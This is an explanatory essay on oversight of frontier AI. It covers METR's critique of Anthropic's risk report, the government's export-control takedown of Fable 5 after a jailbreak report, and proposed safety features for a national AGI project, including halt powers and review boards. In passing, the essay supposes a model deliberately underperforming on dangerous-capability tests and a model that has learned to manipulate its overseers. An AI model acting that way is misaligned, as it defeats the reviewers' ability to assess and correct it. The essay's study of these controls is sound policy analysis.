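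Officials from the Super Intelligence Force agreed these dates with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that President Trump announced the Force in October and put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, its stated task is to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead. The government has thus made one body responsible for both promotion and oversight, as it once did with the Atomic Energy Commission.

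### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best recent evidence of what an outside evaluator can do. Its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's judgement that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

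That makes the reassurance temporary, since the models keep getting more capable. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's own estimate of the speed-up because, it said, the evidence could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence also protects the company from criticism. Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's findings may not have affected the timing.

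METR can find weaknesses that a company has missed or played down, but it can't delay a model, and it depends on the company for access.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

The government showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5, a less restricted model it offered mainly to vetted organisations. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, sent officials a report on the Thursday evening about how to jailbreak the model, or get around its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials.

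According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on Friday to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and that evening it received a letter placing the models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that American export controls on AI had until then mainly covered chips and other hardware.

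Accounts differ on whether the danger justified this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

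The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials hadn't objected to the release date. So either the testers missed a serious danger or the White House withdrew a model that was no more dangerous than its competitors. Either would be a failure of review, and the government hasn't published the evidence that would show which happened.

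More than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in late June, and Fable returned on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The commerce secretary wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Gokkoyun (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the department also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and the government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. One person familiar with the matter had described the controls to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime" when the government first imposed them.

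It is a strange sort of licence, because nobody outside the government knows the standard. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Leicht says such decisions rest on ad hoc evidence and personal loyalties. The order also restricted who could use Anthropic's models but did not restrict its research. Under the order's published terms, the company's American employees could have spent those weeks training a stronger model.

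### What a national programme would change

A merged project could show its reviewers more than companies do now. Anthropic withheld evidence because it might help other developers, but a merged project would have no American competitors. Reviewers with security clearances could also judge a model's answers against classified knowledge of weapons. But the project would shut out almost everyone else. Cleared reviewers could share their disagreements only with people who had the right clearance, whereas METR can now tell the public when it disagrees with Anthropic. Secrecy would also limit what the public could learn from Congress. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask developers under oath whether any safety tests went so badly that they never published the results, but developers in a secret project would have to answer behind closed doors.

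There would probably also be fewer reviewers. Fable had testers from Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private organisations, but a different company reported the jailbreak. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. Two reviewers would each need a 64 per cent chance to do as well. Full access to a project's staff and computers might make up the difference, especially since reviewers who use the same tests tend to miss the same faults. But a project that cut the number of reviewers without giving the rest better access would be more likely to miss faults.

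The best argument for a national project is that it would face less commercial pressure, since it wouldn't need to please customers or prepare to sell shares. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that it could also set a single threshold for stopping work, which no American competitor could gain by ignoring. However, customers and investors sometimes push for caution because they don't want to be associated with a disaster. A state project would also still feel pressure from China, and in the racing model the pressure comes from the fear of losing, whoever funds the work. At the signing of the accord, President Trump said "you're probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

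State law would probably have much less force in a national programme. States generally can't regulate the federal government, and they have limited power over its contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington state law that made it easier for sick federal contract workers at Hanford to claim compensation, because the law singled out the federal government. A contractor running an AI project might still have to obey general state laws, but could expect years of argument over which ones. A federal law could compensate by replacing differing reporting deadlines and regulating training as well as disclosure. The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws, so this layer of review could disappear even without a national project, and without stronger federal review to replace it.

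Whistleblowers might be better or worse off in a national programme. Employees of federal contractors have had legal protection for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" since a 2013 pilot, which Congress made permanent in 2016. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this standard fits AI, where experts disagree about how likely the dangers are and when they might appear. She would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

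A more basic difficulty is that an employee with a security clearance can't take secrets to the press. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Wiblin thinks the resignation and the July hacking did more than anything else to persuade Congress to act on AI. A researcher in a secret project could also resign, but would have to be very careful about explaining why.

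A national project could improve most on the present arrangements, at least on paper, in the authority to halt work. Congress could give named reviewers the power to stop a training run, which no outsider has now. But the Fable episode does not show that officials would use such a power on their own project. In June they were stopping someone else's product, and Anthropic bore most of the burden. In a national project, the White House would have to delay its own work, explain the delay to Congress and worry about China in the meantime.

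### Seven safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse has made the most detailed proposal for safety review inside a national AGI project. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project should exist. The seven features she proposes would address many of the failures of earlier programmes, but most of these features depend on leaders who want them to work.

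Technical teams would report dangers up the chain of command at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list. An emergency channel would be modelled on the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could also file a formal dissent, which a panel from outside their chain of command would have to resolve. They could remain anonymous by having someone else argue the case.

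A requirement to answer safety warnings could have helped the scientists who warned about fallout before the Trinity test, since hardly anyone believed them and nobody had to respond. Faster warnings alone would not have helped much. Joseph Shea was warned about fire in the Apollo cabin months before it happened, but he thought the safety margin was good enough. In an AI programme, safety reports could also be wrong if a model deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

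Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single person on duty, much as Toyota's workers can stop a production line. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, starting with a written justification within the hour. The president could also order a halt. At set checkpoints, such as before training and before internal use, the developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.

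The health physicists at Hanford and the doctors at Mayak had no such power. The proposal's weak point is the safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project should expect to pause. A director facing a pause of unknown length will be tempted to accept a weaker case.

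Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a civilian board of technical experts binding powers to decide whether to train a larger model or use a new one internally. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. The Manhattan Project had a panel of four physicists, but its recommendations weren't binding. She suggests choosing the AI board's members in much the same way as for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The Department of Energy has to respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. She thinks the closest analogy to the AI board is perhaps the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

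A board like this would have made it harder for the Atomic Energy Commission to overrule experts as it did. But the board might not last if the president could replace its members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had set up to be independent. Congress would also need the president's signature to create the board, or enough votes to override a veto. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives in the new Congress. Even if they all voted for the board, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto.

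**Auditors and risk monitors.** One team would check that the project followed its safety rules and that the rules worked. Another team's only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This would address a problem with the atomic bomb, whose own designers calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The arrangement would fail if the estimates had no sound basis, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has an established method for making them. An invented number can be worse than none, because people may treat it as a measurement, as some did with Arthur Compton's three in a million.

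**Separate intelligence on China.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division outside the development teams to track Chinese progress, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate it to justify going faster. The division would also plan for crises, including an American pause, theft of the model weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project. The precedents are the imaginary missile gap and the fear of a German bomb. This separation may not be enough. Some of the highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from Air Force intelligence, which didn't build missiles but belonged to the service that wanted more of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting the division in the Department of Defense, where it could have the same problem.

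A national laboratory would develop ways to check that other countries were keeping to a treaty. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no such means of verification. One possibility is a chip that blocks forbidden calculations. The work could stay outside the secret project, so the United States could share it, even with China. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions while their governments were still rivals.

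Timing is the main difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate of about 18 months for a convincing prototype of a chip with the new controls, and RAND expected that such chips might take several years to develop and deploy. A government that waits until it wants a treaty will start too late, and existing chips wouldn't have the controls.

**Limits on automated research.** The board would limit what AI systems could do without people and how much they could speed up research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up. No earlier programme had this problem, but NASA made a related mistake when it didn't class the launch rehearsal that killed the Apollo 1 crew as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel. Developers could similarly assume that a model is harmless until customers have it. The limit on research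 speed would be very hard to keep, since faster research is one of the main benefits a project would want from its models.

### How much of the lead would review use up?

Suppose the United States is 13 weeks ahead of China. Its project stops three times for review, for four weeks each time, while China continues at its usual speed. The stops reduce the lead to one week. If a review then found a problem that required another four-week stop, the United States would fall three weeks behind.

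The answer depends heavily on the size of the lead, and current estimates differ because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | American lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months | The best Chinese model that anyone can download and the best public closed models, on general benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Downloadable models and closed ones, on cybersecurity |
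| The Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | American and Chinese laboratories in general |
| Computing capacity | About 21 months | The time China would need to match a sevenfold American advantage if its capacity tripled each year |

Sebastian Raschka's figure, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), may understate the lead, because distillation can help a model do well on familiar tests without making it as good at unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's figure is more useful to someone worried about hacking, but it covers only one skill. Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that laboratories haven't released, and a race to AGI would depend mostly on those. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American model weights. If so, the lead in models could be close to zero even if the lead in chips remained.

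A four-week review doesn't always delay a project by four weeks, however. It does so only if the next step has to wait for it and nothing else is holding that step up. If engineers need five weeks to install chips for the next training run, a four-week review of the last model during that time costs nothing. Reviewers can also test early versions while training is still going on, much as the FDA examined vaccine data as it arrived, so that only the final checks have to wait. Suppose this reduces the delay from each review to one week:

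| Lead at the start | Left after three full stops | Left if each review costs one week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| 6 months (26 weeks) | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |
| 9 months (39 weeks) | 27 weeks | 36 weeks |

Holding a new model back from the project's own researchers also delays their work by less than the time it is held back, because they can keep using the old one. Suppose the new model would make research 25 per cent faster and is held back for four weeks. The researchers do four weeks' work at the old speed when they could have done five, and they need 0.8 weeks with the new model to make up the difference. If the model doubled the speed of research, the same four weeks would put them two weeks behind.

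Review before public release slows a developer in a race even less, since it delays customers' access but not research. Companies would have lost sales during the 90 days in the draft of the June order, but they could have kept developing new models. Because this kind of review doesn't restrict research, it does nothing about a model that causes harm while its developers are using it. A director who wanted to look careful without losing time would still choose it.

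A national project might also start with a bigger lead. If pooling the companies' chips added three to five months, as the rough estimate above suggests, that would be enough time for all three full stops. But the director would have to choose to use that time for review while officials asked why the project wasn't using it to get further ahead. A director who doesn't know whether China is three or nine months behind will probably plan for three.
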